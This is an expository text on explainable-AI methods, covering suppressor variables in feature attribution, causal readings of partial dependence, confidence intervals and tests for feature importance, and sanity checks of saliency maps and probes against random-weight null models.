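The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normal with mean zero, do not depend on $Y$, and have a correlation $c$ with each other. Only $X_1$ contains information about the outcome by itself. But $X_2$ reveals part of the noise in $X_1$, so the best classifier subtracts a multiple of it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the weights of this classifier, scaled so that their squares sum to 1:

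$$w_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},\qquad w_2=-\frac{k}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},\qquad k=c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, $k$ is about 1.01, so the weights are 0.70 on the informative feature and $-0.71$ on the unrelated one. The classifier has good reason to use both. With $X_1$ alone, the best possible accuracy is about 87%, and with both features it is about 97%.

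A reader who treats the weights as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that $X_2$ matters slightly more than $X_1$. This linear model has only two features and is about as interpretable as models get, so choosing an interpretable model does not prevent the mistake.

Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement that would rule it out. A feature attribution method has the *statistical association property* if a non-zero score always indicates that the feature is associated with the outcome:

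$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y .$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Under this requirement, a method may miss associated features but must not highlight unrelated ones. Most common methods violate it. The table applies these methods to the example, using squared error for those that need a loss.

| Method | Result for $X_2$, which is unrelated to the outcome |
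|---|---|
| Model weight or gradient | $-0.71$ |
| LIME | Roughly proportional to $-0.71$ |
| Partial dependence | A line with slope $-0.71$ |
| Marginal Shapley value | $-0.71$ times the feature's value |
| Conditional Shapley value | Generally not zero, and dependent on both features |
| Integrated Gradients | $-0.71$ times the distance from the baseline |
| Permutation importance | 0.51, against 1.91 for $X_1$ |
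| Pixel flipping (deleting a feature) | 0.25, against 1.02 for $X_1$ |
| Nearest counterfactual | Changes $X_2$ slightly more than $X_1$ |
| Conditional version of partial dependence | A flat line |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which pass a prediction backwards through a network's layers, are also violators because they reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

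Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't solve the problem. When $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the classifier's score is 0.69. The marginal values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.41 and $-0.71$, and the conditional values are 0.82 and $-0.13$. Learning $x_2$ first leaves the expected score at zero, as it should. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ changes the expected score, because it shows how much of $x_1$ was noise. The Shapley formula averages over both orders, so $x_2$ still gets a nonzero value.

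The methods that pass rely on the relation between one feature and the model's output. The covariance in the last row, which Haufe proposed with other colleagues in 2014 under the name "activation pattern", is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,\,w_1X_1+w_2X_2)=0.70\times 0.506-0.71\times 0.5\approx 0 .$$

The two terms cancel because the classifier uses $X_2$ to remove the trace of $X_2$ from its score. Wilming and colleagues also found that one Shapley variant, which divides the share of variance explained among the features, assigns zero to $X_2$ if the analyst uses a single model, but not if she retrains the model for each set of features.

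### Are these methods wrong?

One reply is that the methods in the upper part of the table correctly describe what the model computes. If $X_1$ is held fixed, the model's output falls by 0.71 for each unit increase in $X_2$. A developer who deleted $X_2$ because its score was zero would lose ten points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not write about suppressors, but their position supports this reply. They argue that in most applications the aim is to explain the model itself, and that a feature's score should be zero only if the model ignores it.

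Haufe and colleagues respond that people rarely want to know only that. They want to diagnose faults, discover associations or find something to change, which all depend on how the data arose. A hiring model with a large weight on gender may be using gender to predict performance or removing a gender difference from a biased test score, and the weight alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who sees that sex influences a diagnosis and wrongly concludes that the disease is more common in one sex.

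This defence succeeds against the clinician's conclusion. Anyone who claims that a highlighted feature is associated with a disease needs a method with the association property, or a separate test of the association. But Haufe and colleagues make too strong a claim when they call the property necessary for all of these purposes.

A suppressor's predictive value is a property of the population, not just of one fitted model. The best possible predictor with $X_2$ is right 97% of the time, and the best possible one without it is right 87% of the time. One question that Freiesleben and colleagues propose for scientific inference is how much worse prediction becomes without a feature, and here the correct answer is not zero. In the data-generating process, $X_2$ has no association with the outcome by itself but a strong one among cases with the same $X_1$.

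Interactions are a harder case. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when a person has one of two gene variants but not both, and each variant independently occurs in half the population. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. A method with the association property would have to give both a score of zero. Yet Haufe and colleagues list unknown genetic interactions among the things scientists hope to discover with explanations. Their definition tests features one at a time, and Wilming and colleagues left interactions to future work.

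An analyst can report a feature's weight or permutation importance next to the feature's association with the outcome on its own. A high weight or importance with no such association suggests either a suppressor or an interaction, and deciding between them requires knowing how the data arose. Real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the outcome, so the contrast will usually be less clear than in the example.

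### When does a curve show an effect?

Partial dependence comes surprisingly close to a standard tool for predicting what an intervention would do. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that it has exactly the same formula as Pearl's *back-door adjustment*. If $W$ stands for all features other than $X$, the adjustment is

$$E[Y\mid do(X=x)]=E_W\big[E[Y\mid X=x,\,W]\big].$$

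The left side is the average outcome if someone set $X$ to $x$ for everybody. The right side is the average outcome for each kind of patient with $X=x$, averaged over all kinds of patient in their usual proportions. Partial dependence replaces the inner average with the model's prediction $f(x,W)$.

The curve therefore equals the causal effect under two main conditions. First, the model must recover the true regression, so that $f(x,W)=E[Y\mid X=x,W]$. Second, the features in $W$ must block all confounding by common causes of $X$ and $Y$, and none of them may be a consequence of $X$. The data must also contain patients of every kind at each value of $X$, or the model has to extrapolate to meet the first condition.

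In the hospital model with blood pressure and age, suppose that age is the only common cause of high blood pressure and complications. The partial dependence curve, which rises by 0.020 over 10 mmHg, then shows the effect of changing blood pressure. The conditional curve, which rises by 0.026, also includes the effect of being older. Partial dependence is therefore the right average for predicting the effect of a treatment, even though it is the wrong one for describing groups of patients. If unrecorded kidney damage is also a common cause, neither curve shows the effect of changing blood pressure.

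A perfectly accurate model can still fail the second condition. Let $X$ be the dose of a drug, $M$ its concentration in the blood and $Y$ the relief of symptoms. Each unit of dose raises the concentration by 3, people also differ in concentration for other reasons, and relief is exactly $Y=2M$. A model that receives both features will learn $f(x,m)=2m$, which makes no errors. Its partial dependence on the dose is

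$$\mathrm{PD}_X(x)=E[2M],$$

which is the same for every $x$. The curve is flat, although raising the dose by 1 raises relief by $2\times 3=6$. The model doesn't need the dose because the concentration already contains its effect. Without the concentration column, and if doctors had assigned doses at random, the model would predict less well and its curve would have the correct slope of 6.

The suppressor example has the opposite problem. Partial dependence on $X_2$ slopes steeply, but Haufe and colleagues point out that no intervention on $X_2$ would change the outcome. If $X_2$ is the baseline of a blood marker, for example, the measured marker $X_1$ is a consequence of both the baseline and the disease, so holding $X_1$ fixed violates the second condition. Advice based on counterfactuals has the same weakness, because the change that reverses a model's prediction may be to a symptom, and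 treating the symptom need not affect the disease.

Data alone cannot establish which of these situations applies. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the conditional expectation in the Shapley formula with one under intervention, so the scores depend explicitly on the causal structure. For two correlated features, these scores equal the marginal ones if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other. The ordinary conditional scores are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to supply the causal diagram. Even then, the scores describe effects on the prediction, and Freiesleben and colleagues warn that these may not be effects on the outcome.

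### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known case of this confusion comes from the treatment of pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) returned to the problem. One of the original models, a set of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this care lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

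The rule was true of the model and of the records. It was probably true of the population too, as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients the same way. But it was badly wrong as a guide to which patients to send home. Suppose that 10% of ordinary patients die, and that among patients with asthma 6% die with intensive care and 20% without it. An accurate model would predict a lower risk for asthma patients, 6% against 10%. A hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would raise their death rate from 6% to 20%.

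Better adjustment for confounding would not have fixed the rule. The hospital has to decide how to intervene on care, but the rule is about asthma, and the asthma patients' low death rate already reflected the benefit of intensive care. To predict what would happen if a patient were sent home, a model would have to include the treatment and learn from enough asthma patients who went without it. There were few such patients because hospitals made sure that most people with asthma received intensive care.

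The researchers rejected the original project's most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same asthma pattern and others like it that nobody could see. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 learned the asthma pattern too, but showed it as a separate term that doctors could remove or redraw. Choosing a replacement takes medical judgement, because the records contain little evidence of how asthma patients fare without intensive care.

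## How uncertain is an explanation?

Two very different models, trained about two decades apart, both predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, so the pattern was not an accident of one training run. An analyst with one model and one importance score can't tell whether the score is such an accident. If the hospital had trained its model on other patients or started from another random seed, blood pressure might have come out twice as important, or not important at all.

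An error bar is useful only if it covers the variation relevant to the question. Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets for an importance estimate. *Model importance* concerns one fitted model. *Learner importance* is the average over all the models that a training procedure would produce from new samples of a given size. Importance for the *data-generating process* concerns the best possible predictor, which is unknown in practice. An interval for model importance is usually too narrow for learner importance, and an interval for learner importance may be centred on the wrong value for the data-generating process.

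### Four sources of variation

In the earlier example, blood pressure had a permutation importance of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, estimated from 400 test patients. That standard error reflects the uncertainty from the *test sample*. The explanation also depends on the *training sample*, because training on other patients would have produced a different model. Choices made during training add further uncertainty. The random seed determines, for example, a neural network's starting weights, and tuning selects settings such as the depth of a tree, often through a random search. Many explanation methods also sample randomly. Permutation importance depends on the shuffle, and SHAP software often tries only a random selection of the orders in which features could be learned, because 20 features have more than two quintillion possible orders.

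If these sources act independently, their variances add up. Suppose the importance of blood pressure has a standard deviation of 0.03 across training samples, 0.01 across seeds and tuning runs, and 0.005 across shuffles. The total is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2+0.03^2+0.01^2+0.005^2}\approx 0.038 .$$

The importance is 2.5 standard errors above zero for this one model, but only 1.3 above zero as an estimate for the models the learner typically produces. The analyst can remove most of the shuffling noise by repeating the shuffle more times, but reducing the two largest terms requires data from more patients.

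| Interval | Test sample | Training sample | Seed and tuning | Method's own sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error over test patients, one fitted model | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Spread over repeated shuffles or feature orders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Spread over refits, corrected for overlap | Yes | Yes, approximately | Yes, if every refit has a new seed and new tuning | Yes |
| Large-sample interval for a population quantity | Yes | Assumed negligible | Assumed negligible | Depends on the method |

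### Fifteen refits

In 2023, Christoph Molnar, Timo Freiesleben and co-authors proposed a way to include the training sample. Golchian and Wright, who build on this proposal, describe its first step as defining the truth by applying the explanation method to the true function $f$ instead of the fitted model $\hat f$. The explanation of a fitted model is then an estimator of that truth, with a bias and a variance over repeated training.

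The analyst can estimate the variance by retraining the model. She draws a random 63.2% of the patients (about the share of distinct patients in a bootstrap sample), trains a model on them and computes the permutation importance on the rest. She does this 15 times and averages the results.

Suppose the 15 scores for kidney function have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the mean would be $0.03/\sqrt{15}=0.0077$. For 15 values, the $t$-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.14 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval would be $0.10\pm 0.017$.

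But they aren't independent, because any two training sets have about 63% of their patients in common. If the hospital's file happens to contain unusually many people with kidney disease, so will nearly every subsample. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction for this in 2003. For $k$ refits with standard deviation $s$, it estimates the variance of the mean as

$$\Big(\frac1k+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)s^2 .$$

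Here the bracket is $1/15+0.368/0.632=0.649$. The standard error rises to $\sqrt{0.649}\times 0.03=0.024$ and the interval widens to $0.10\pm 0.052$, three times the naive width.

The second term comes from the correlation $\rho$ between the scores of any two refits. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ scores has variance $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)/k\big)$. The sample variance of the scores estimates only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, because variation common to all refits shifts every score equally. Dividing the first variance by the second gives $1/k+\rho/(1-\rho)$. Nadeau and Bengio get their formula by setting $\rho$ to the share of patients in the test set, 0.368. This value is a convenient guess rather than an estimate from the data, and Golchian and Wright warn that the correction is valid only under strong assumptions that often fail in practice.

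The second term also doesn't shrink as $k$ grows. With 1,000 refits the interval would still be about $\pm 0.045$, because refitting doesn't add data from new patients.

For partial dependence, the analyst applies the same formula at each blood pressure on the grid. If the 15 curves have a standard deviation of 0.01 at 150 mmHg, the interval there is $\pm 0.017$. Each interval covers a single point, so the band they form may fail to contain the whole curve more than 5% of the time. The band can also hide a reliable slope, because curves that differ mainly in overall height produce a wide band even if all 15 rise equally steeply. To assess the slope, the analyst should take the difference between 150 and 140 mmHg in each refit and compute the interval from those 15 differences.

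In Golchian and Wright's simulations, intervals without the correction generally had poor coverage, as Molnar and his co-authors had already found for complete data. Burk and colleagues describe coverage with the correction as better but still imperfect. The usual advice is to refit the model 10 to 15 times, and their software issues a warning below 10.

The simulations tested whether the intervals contained the learner's average importance, which Golchian and Wright calculated from 10,000 artificial datasets. An interval can contain this average and still miss the truth about patients if the learner is biased. Burk and colleagues give an example, though they don't draw attention to it, in which the outcome is $y=2x_1+x_3$ plus noise. The feature $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. With boosted trees and 10 refits, the corrected interval for the importance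 of $x_2$ ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017 on the $R^2$ scale, which excludes zero. This is probably correct for the learner, since the trees can make slight use of $x_2$ as a substitute for $x_1$, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x_2$ adds information about the outcome.

Missing values add a fifth source of variation. Multiple imputation accounts for it if the analyst repeats the whole analysis on each filled-in copy of the dataset and adds the variation between copies to the variation within them. In most of Golchian and Wright's settings, only this approach came close to the nominal coverage. They also deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines and trained boosted trees to predict quality. Filling the gaps with each feature's mean raised the squared error moderately, from 0.41 to 0.48, but drastically understated the importance of alcohol, the most important feature. Multiple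 imputation requires much more computing. Here it took 600 models, 15 refits for each of 40 filled-in copies.

### How much prediction is lost without a feature?

A different approach is to make the population quantity itself the target. *Leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO), which Jing Lei and co-authors proposed in 2018, trains the learner once with all features and once without the feature of interest, then compares the losses. Brian Williamson and co-authors developed a general framework for such comparisons, in which the fitted models serve only to estimate a difference between the two best possible predictors:

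$$\psi_j=E\big[L(Y,m_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big]-E\big[L(Y,m(X))\big].$$

Here $m$ is the best predictor with all features, and $m_{-j}$ is the best one without feature $j$. Under squared error, $\psi_j$ equals the average squared difference between their predictions, $E\big[(m(X)-m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]$.

To estimate $\psi_j$, the analyst splits the sample, trains both models on one part and compares their losses on the other. Suppose the difference in squared error across 2,500 test patients has a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is $0.06/\sqrt{2500}=0.0012$, and the 95% interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0064.

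The interval is valid for the best possible predictors, even though the calculation looks the same as the one for a single fitted model. The justification uses the *influence function*. Adding a few more patients exactly like patient $i$ to the population would shift the estimand slightly, and the influence of patient $i$ is that shift per unit of added weight. In large samples, the error of a good estimator is approximately the average influence of the patients in the sample, so the spread of the influences determines the standard error.

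Adding patients also changes which predictors are best, but this has almost no effect on the loss because the best predictors already minimise it. If a prediction differs from the best one by 0.01, the expected squared error rises by only 0.0001. The influence of patient $i$ is therefore that patient's difference in loss, minus $\psi_j$. For the same reason, the analyst can use imperfect models if their typical error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, as in debiased machine learning.

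Other estimands are more sensitive to errors in the fitted models, and for those the influence function also provides a correction. The analyst estimates each test patient's influence and adds the average to her first estimate, which gives a one-step estimator. The average would be close to zero if the models were right, and when they are wrong, adding it removes most of the resulting bias.

### When the true importance is zero

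The theory fails when a feature adds nothing, which is the case analysts most want to test. The best predictors with and without it are then identical, so every patient's difference in loss is zero, and so is the theoretical standard error. In practice, the errors of the two fitted models still differ. That difference is negligible under the theory's assumptions, but here it is all that remains, and it need not be normally distributed or centred on zero.

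Burk and colleagues applied LOCO with random forests to their simulated data, where neither $x_2$ nor $x_4$ adds any information. Yet the adjusted p-values were about $2\times 10^{-8}$ for $x_2$ and $2\times 10^{-33}$ for $x_4$, probably because of a default setting. The forest chooses each split from a random subset of the features, and the size of that subset is the square root of the number of features, rounded down. Removing any of the four features, useful or not, therefore shrinks the subset from two features to one, which changes how the forest learns. The p-values are strong evidence that the two fitted forests differ in accuracy, but they are no evidence that $x_4$ carries information.

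One remedy is to split the test patients further. The analyst measures the full model's loss on half of them and the reduced model's loss on the other half. The two averages then vary independently, so the standard error stays above zero even if the feature is useless. But the estimate becomes much less precise. If individual squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, comparing two groups of 1,250 patients gives a standard error of 0.008. The importance of 0.004 is then only half a standard error above zero, down from more than three when both models predicted for the same patients.

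In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) avoid this loss when studying which features predict who benefits from a treatment. The loss arises because importance is an average of squares, and a square is flat at zero, so small departures from zero barely change the importance. They instead work with the unsquared difference, a function that assigns each patient a positive or negative number. This function is generally too irregular to estimate at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, so they smooth it by averaging over similar patients. They then test whether the whole function is zero, using a bootstrap to determine how large a departure chance could produce. A rejection means the feature matters for at least some patients.

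Even a valid test of zero importance depends on how importance is measured. Morzywołek and colleagues point out that a feature's Shapley value is less vulnerable than its LOCO importance to a single near-duplicate, but it too will be close to zero if the feature is highly correlated with many others.

### Replacing a column at random

The *conditional randomisation test* uses another route to a p-value. Its null hypothesis is that a feature carries no information about the outcome once the other features are known:

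$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}.$$

This is a claim about patients and doesn't involve any fitted model. Emmanuel Candès and co-authors formalised the test in 2017.

Suppose the analyst knows how blood pressure varies among patients of a given age, weight and kidney function. For every patient, she draws a new reading from that distribution. The artificial column has the same relationship to the other features as the real one but no link of its own to complications. She makes 999 such columns. Using a model trained on other patients, she then measures how well each column predicts the outcomes when it takes the place of the real readings. If the null hypothesis is true, the real column is just one more draw, and its rank among the 1,000 is equally likely to be any number. With $B$ artificial columns, of which $b$ do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

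$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

If 19 of the 999 do at least as well, $p$ is 0.02. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so an analyst who tests 20 features and divides the 5% level by 20 needs at least 399 columns to reject anything.

If the distribution is right, the false-positive rate is correct in samples of any size, however bad the predictive model is. A bad model only makes real effects harder to detect. Shah and Peters showed that a useful test of this hypothesis needs assumptions, and the conditional randomisation test makes assumptions only about the features. This is often reasonable because there can be far more data on the features than on the outcomes. For example, a hospital may know the outcomes of only 2,000 operations but have blood pressure, age and weight for a million people.

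If the assumed distribution is wrong, the test can fail. Suppose blood pressure rises with age more steeply than the analyst assumed. The real blood pressure column then contains more information about age than the artificial ones. If the model has not captured the effect of age perfectly, the real column will predict better for that reason alone.

Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, uses TabPFN to estimate the distribution, draw the artificial readings and predict the outcome. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables so that it can make predictions from a new table without further training. On 11 kinds of simulated data, with five runs each, the false-positive rate at the 5% level was between 0 and 10%. The test found all relevant features in eight of the 11 settings.

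Five runs are too few to establish calibration. The 10% rate comes from a setting with four irrelevant features, so it amounts to two rejections in 20 tests. Two or more would occur about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent and the true rate were 5%. Across all settings, the published rates imply about eight false positives in 280 tests, which is reassuring. The power is less consistent. When the outcome was the sine of one feature plus noise, and a second feature was a near-copy of the first, the test never detected the first feature. The validity claimed in the title also depends on how accurately TabPFN reproduces the feature distribution, and Salem suspects that errors there caused the higher false-positive rates.

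The *xplainfi* software includes a related test, conditional predictive impact, which compares each patient's loss before and after replacing a feature with an artificial copy. On the simulated data where LOCO had failed, the adjusted p-values were 0.11 for $x_2$ and 0.40 for $x_4$, so the test correctly rejected the null hypothesis for neither. One dataset doesn't measure a false-positive rate, but it does show that two tests of nearly the same question can give opposite results on the same data. Neither this test's p-values nor those from conditional randomisation measure how important a feature is.

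### Intervals for Shapley values

The standard summary chart for SHAP shows one bar per feature, whose length is the mean absolute Shapley value over all patients. Because absolute values cannot be negative, noise makes the bar longer. Suppose a feature has no effect, but its estimated Shapley values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their mean is close to zero, but the mean of their absolute values is about 0.016. Testing the model on more patients narrows the uncertainty around 0.016, even though the true value is zero.

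Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive intervals for this quantity and for the mean squared Shapley value. They write that no method existed for either, although software routinely computes both. Their target uses marginal Shapley values of the true regression $E[Y\mid X]$ instead of a fitted model, so it describes the population.

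Their estimator adds two corrections to the simple average, one for errors in the estimated Shapley values and one for errors in the regression used to compute those values. It averages over pairs of patients because a marginal Shapley value combines one patient's features with another's.

The absolute value needs extra treatment because it has a kink at zero, where the usual theory requires a smooth curve. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with

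$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|).$$

With $\beta=100$, a Shapley value of 0.04 stays practically the same, while one of 0.001 shrinks to 0.0001. As the sample grows, $\beta$ must grow fast enough for the distortion to disappear, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$ so that the curve doesn't become too sharp for the corrections to work.

The intervals are valid in large samples if the outcome is bounded and the regression and Shapley estimates converge fast enough. Every mixture of two patients' features must also be possible in the population, a condition that data on sex and pregnancy violate. If the true importance is zero, the variance vanishes here too. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a fixed minimum for the estimated variance, which makes the interval safe but sometimes too wide. They leave general tests of whether a feature matters to future work. The main text doesn't report how often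 the intervals contain the true importance in smaller samples, such as 500 patients.

Burk and colleagues were more cautious with SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's predictive performance among the features. Its inventors built intervals from the variation between randomly sampled feature orders. *xplainfi* computes SAGE scores but omits these intervals because their coverage is unclear. The objection is sound, because the intervals narrow as the computer samples more orders, even if the patients and the model stay the same. They add that there are too few established techniques and coverage studies for the package to offer more, and that giving users unvalidated techniques would be inappropriate.

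*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) aims to fill this gap for the conditional version. Its measure takes a prediction function as given and credits each feature for how much it reduces the squared error of a guess at the function's output. The scores add up to the variance of the predictions, and the measure doesn't use patients' actual outcomes.

Each guess is an average over randomly drawn values of the unknown features. With 20 draws, the noise in that average inflates the squared error by a twentieth of the variance of the draws. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two sets of ten, makes a guess from each set and multiplies the errors of the two guesses. The noise in one set is independent of the noise in the other, so on average the product equals the squared error without the noise.

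In simulations with 500 observations and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 datasets, which is consistent with correct coverage. But the conditional and marginal versions are identical in that case. When two features had a correlation of 0.6, their coverage was 93% and 78%. At 0.9 it fell to 73% and 68%, and Gnasso reports that larger samples did not help. When he assumed the wrong form of dependence between two features, coverage was 80% and 88%. So the intervals are least reliable where the conditional version differs most from the marginal one. For correlations near 0.9, he recommends scoring the correlated features as a group or using a bootstrap standard error.

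His theorem also assumes a positive variance, which excludes features with zero importance. The evidence for this case is only empirical: in 80 simulated datasets with such a feature, the test rejected at the intended 5% rate. In two real datasets, on concrete strength and California house prices, all eight features were significant even after correction for multiple testing. This doesn't show that the model uses all eight, since a feature can also get a high conditional score merely by being correlated with one the model uses.

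Tests for a single trained model are also appearing. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) build them from local Shapley values in a study of relapse among 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes influence the stage of the disease and not the reverse, so the researchers compute the Shapley values by averaging only over orders in which the genes come before the stage. In a small simulation, this restriction changed the genes from half as important as another feature to twice as important. The restricted and unrestricted versions estimate different quantities, so an error bar for either one would not include this difference.

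### Which explanations have valid intervals?

The best-supported intervals are for global explanations of tabular data. For permutation importance of one fitted model, the ordinary standard error over test patients is enough. For the learner's average importance or partial dependence, the corrected refit interval is a usable approximation. Intervals for lost predictive power in the population rest on developed theory, as long as the analyst treats zero importance separately. Intervals for Shapley values are too new to trust unless they have been checked in simulations that resemble the data at hand. Only three of the nine R and Python packages that Burk and colleagues compare offer confidence intervals or tests, and one of those offers them mainly for a fixed model.

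Uncertainty is harder to estimate for local explanations because few patients closely resemble any given patient. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a method that produces intervals for an individual Shapley value by averaging over nearby cases. The method requires a smooth function, and its error shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. At a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, for example, halving the error takes eight times as many patients instead of four.

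Most heat maps for images and word scores for language models lack valid intervals. Refitting the model is the obvious way to get them, but few laboratories can train a large language model 15 times to put an error bar on one explanation. The conditional methods would need the distribution of a patch of pixels given the rest of the image, or of a word given the rest of the text. The theory for marginal SHAP requires that any mixture of two inputs could occur, which is plainly false for photographs. An analyst can run LIME on the same image 100 times and report the spread, but that interval reflects only the randomness in LIME's own sampling, and she can make it as narrow as she likes by drawing more altered copies of the image.

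## Could the same explanation have come from a model that learned nothing?

In 2009, Craig Bennett and co-authors put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels in its brain that were significantly related to the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The software tests each voxel separately, so in a scan with 8,000 voxels and a significance threshold of 0.1%, noise alone will make about eight voxels significant.

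Error bars give little protection against such results. LIME scores for a network with random weights can be just as precise as those for a trained network. To find out whether an explanation reflects anything the model learned, an analyst has to run the same analysis on a *null model*, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism she claims to have found.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of this kind on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between a sentence's sentiment and the main components of each layer's activations. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, as one would expect, because noise alone would make about 5 in every 100 significant.

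Two corrections are common. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.00017, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. It sorts the p-values, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\times 0.05/300$, and treats every result up to that rank as significant. Méloux and colleagues don't expect the correlations in the random network to remain significant after either correction.

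Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove their second result, in which a linear probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance. This is probably because a random network, unlike a dead salmon, still responds to its input. Even random weights turn "awful" and "superb" into different activations, so the probe can learn which words go with which sentiment even though the network has learned nothing.

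### Saliency maps and random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made the best-known comparison with random networks, using image classifiers, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a saliency map for a trained classifier, then replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the map for the same picture. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a saliency map for a CT scan is the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

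Guided backpropagation failed both tests. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps look cleaner than plain gradients. The maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, passed.

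Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, so their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. But in the absolute values of the scores, the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This is because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the scores partly reproduce the picture itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

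The test has since drawn two criticisms. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in it. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the image, so a random network and a trained one can both highlight it, and for the trained one this is correct. The two maps then agree even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Their evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but it is enough to show that whether a method passes the test depends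 on the task.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to both the scoring and the randomisation. The score rewards maps that change when the model is randomised, which gives noisy methods such as the plain gradient an advantage. They prove that, under mild conditions, a map of uncorrelated random pixels gets the best possible expected score on a common measure of image similarity.

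They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers of a network become random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay unimportant in the map. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer barely altered some of the outputs.

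Several of these researchers had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that score badly on the test, but their argument holds regardless. Similar maps count against a method only if the correct maps for the two networks differ. Even when a method does produce different maps, that is weak evidence in its favor, since noise can also produce them.

### Testing a concept

Also in 2018, Been Kim and co-authors built a significance test into an explanation method. A *concept vector* is a direction in a network's activations that separates pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. The concept's score for the class "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra output. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction, so they proposed training the vector many times, typically 500, against different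 random pictures. A $t$-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The test has the same weakness as an uncorrected interval over refits. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045, and an average of 0.51 is significant. More runs would make a smaller deviation from 0.5 significant, even though every run uses the same pictures of stripes. The null hypothesis is also about the concept, and the test keeps the trained network fixed, so a rejection doesn't show that training produced the sensitivity to stripes.

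### Ranking a network among random ones

Méloux and colleagues describe a general test for any explanation method that has a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy. The analyst applies the method to the trained network and records the score $T_{\text{obs}}$. She then generates $B$ null models, applies the same method to each and counts how many score at least as high:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

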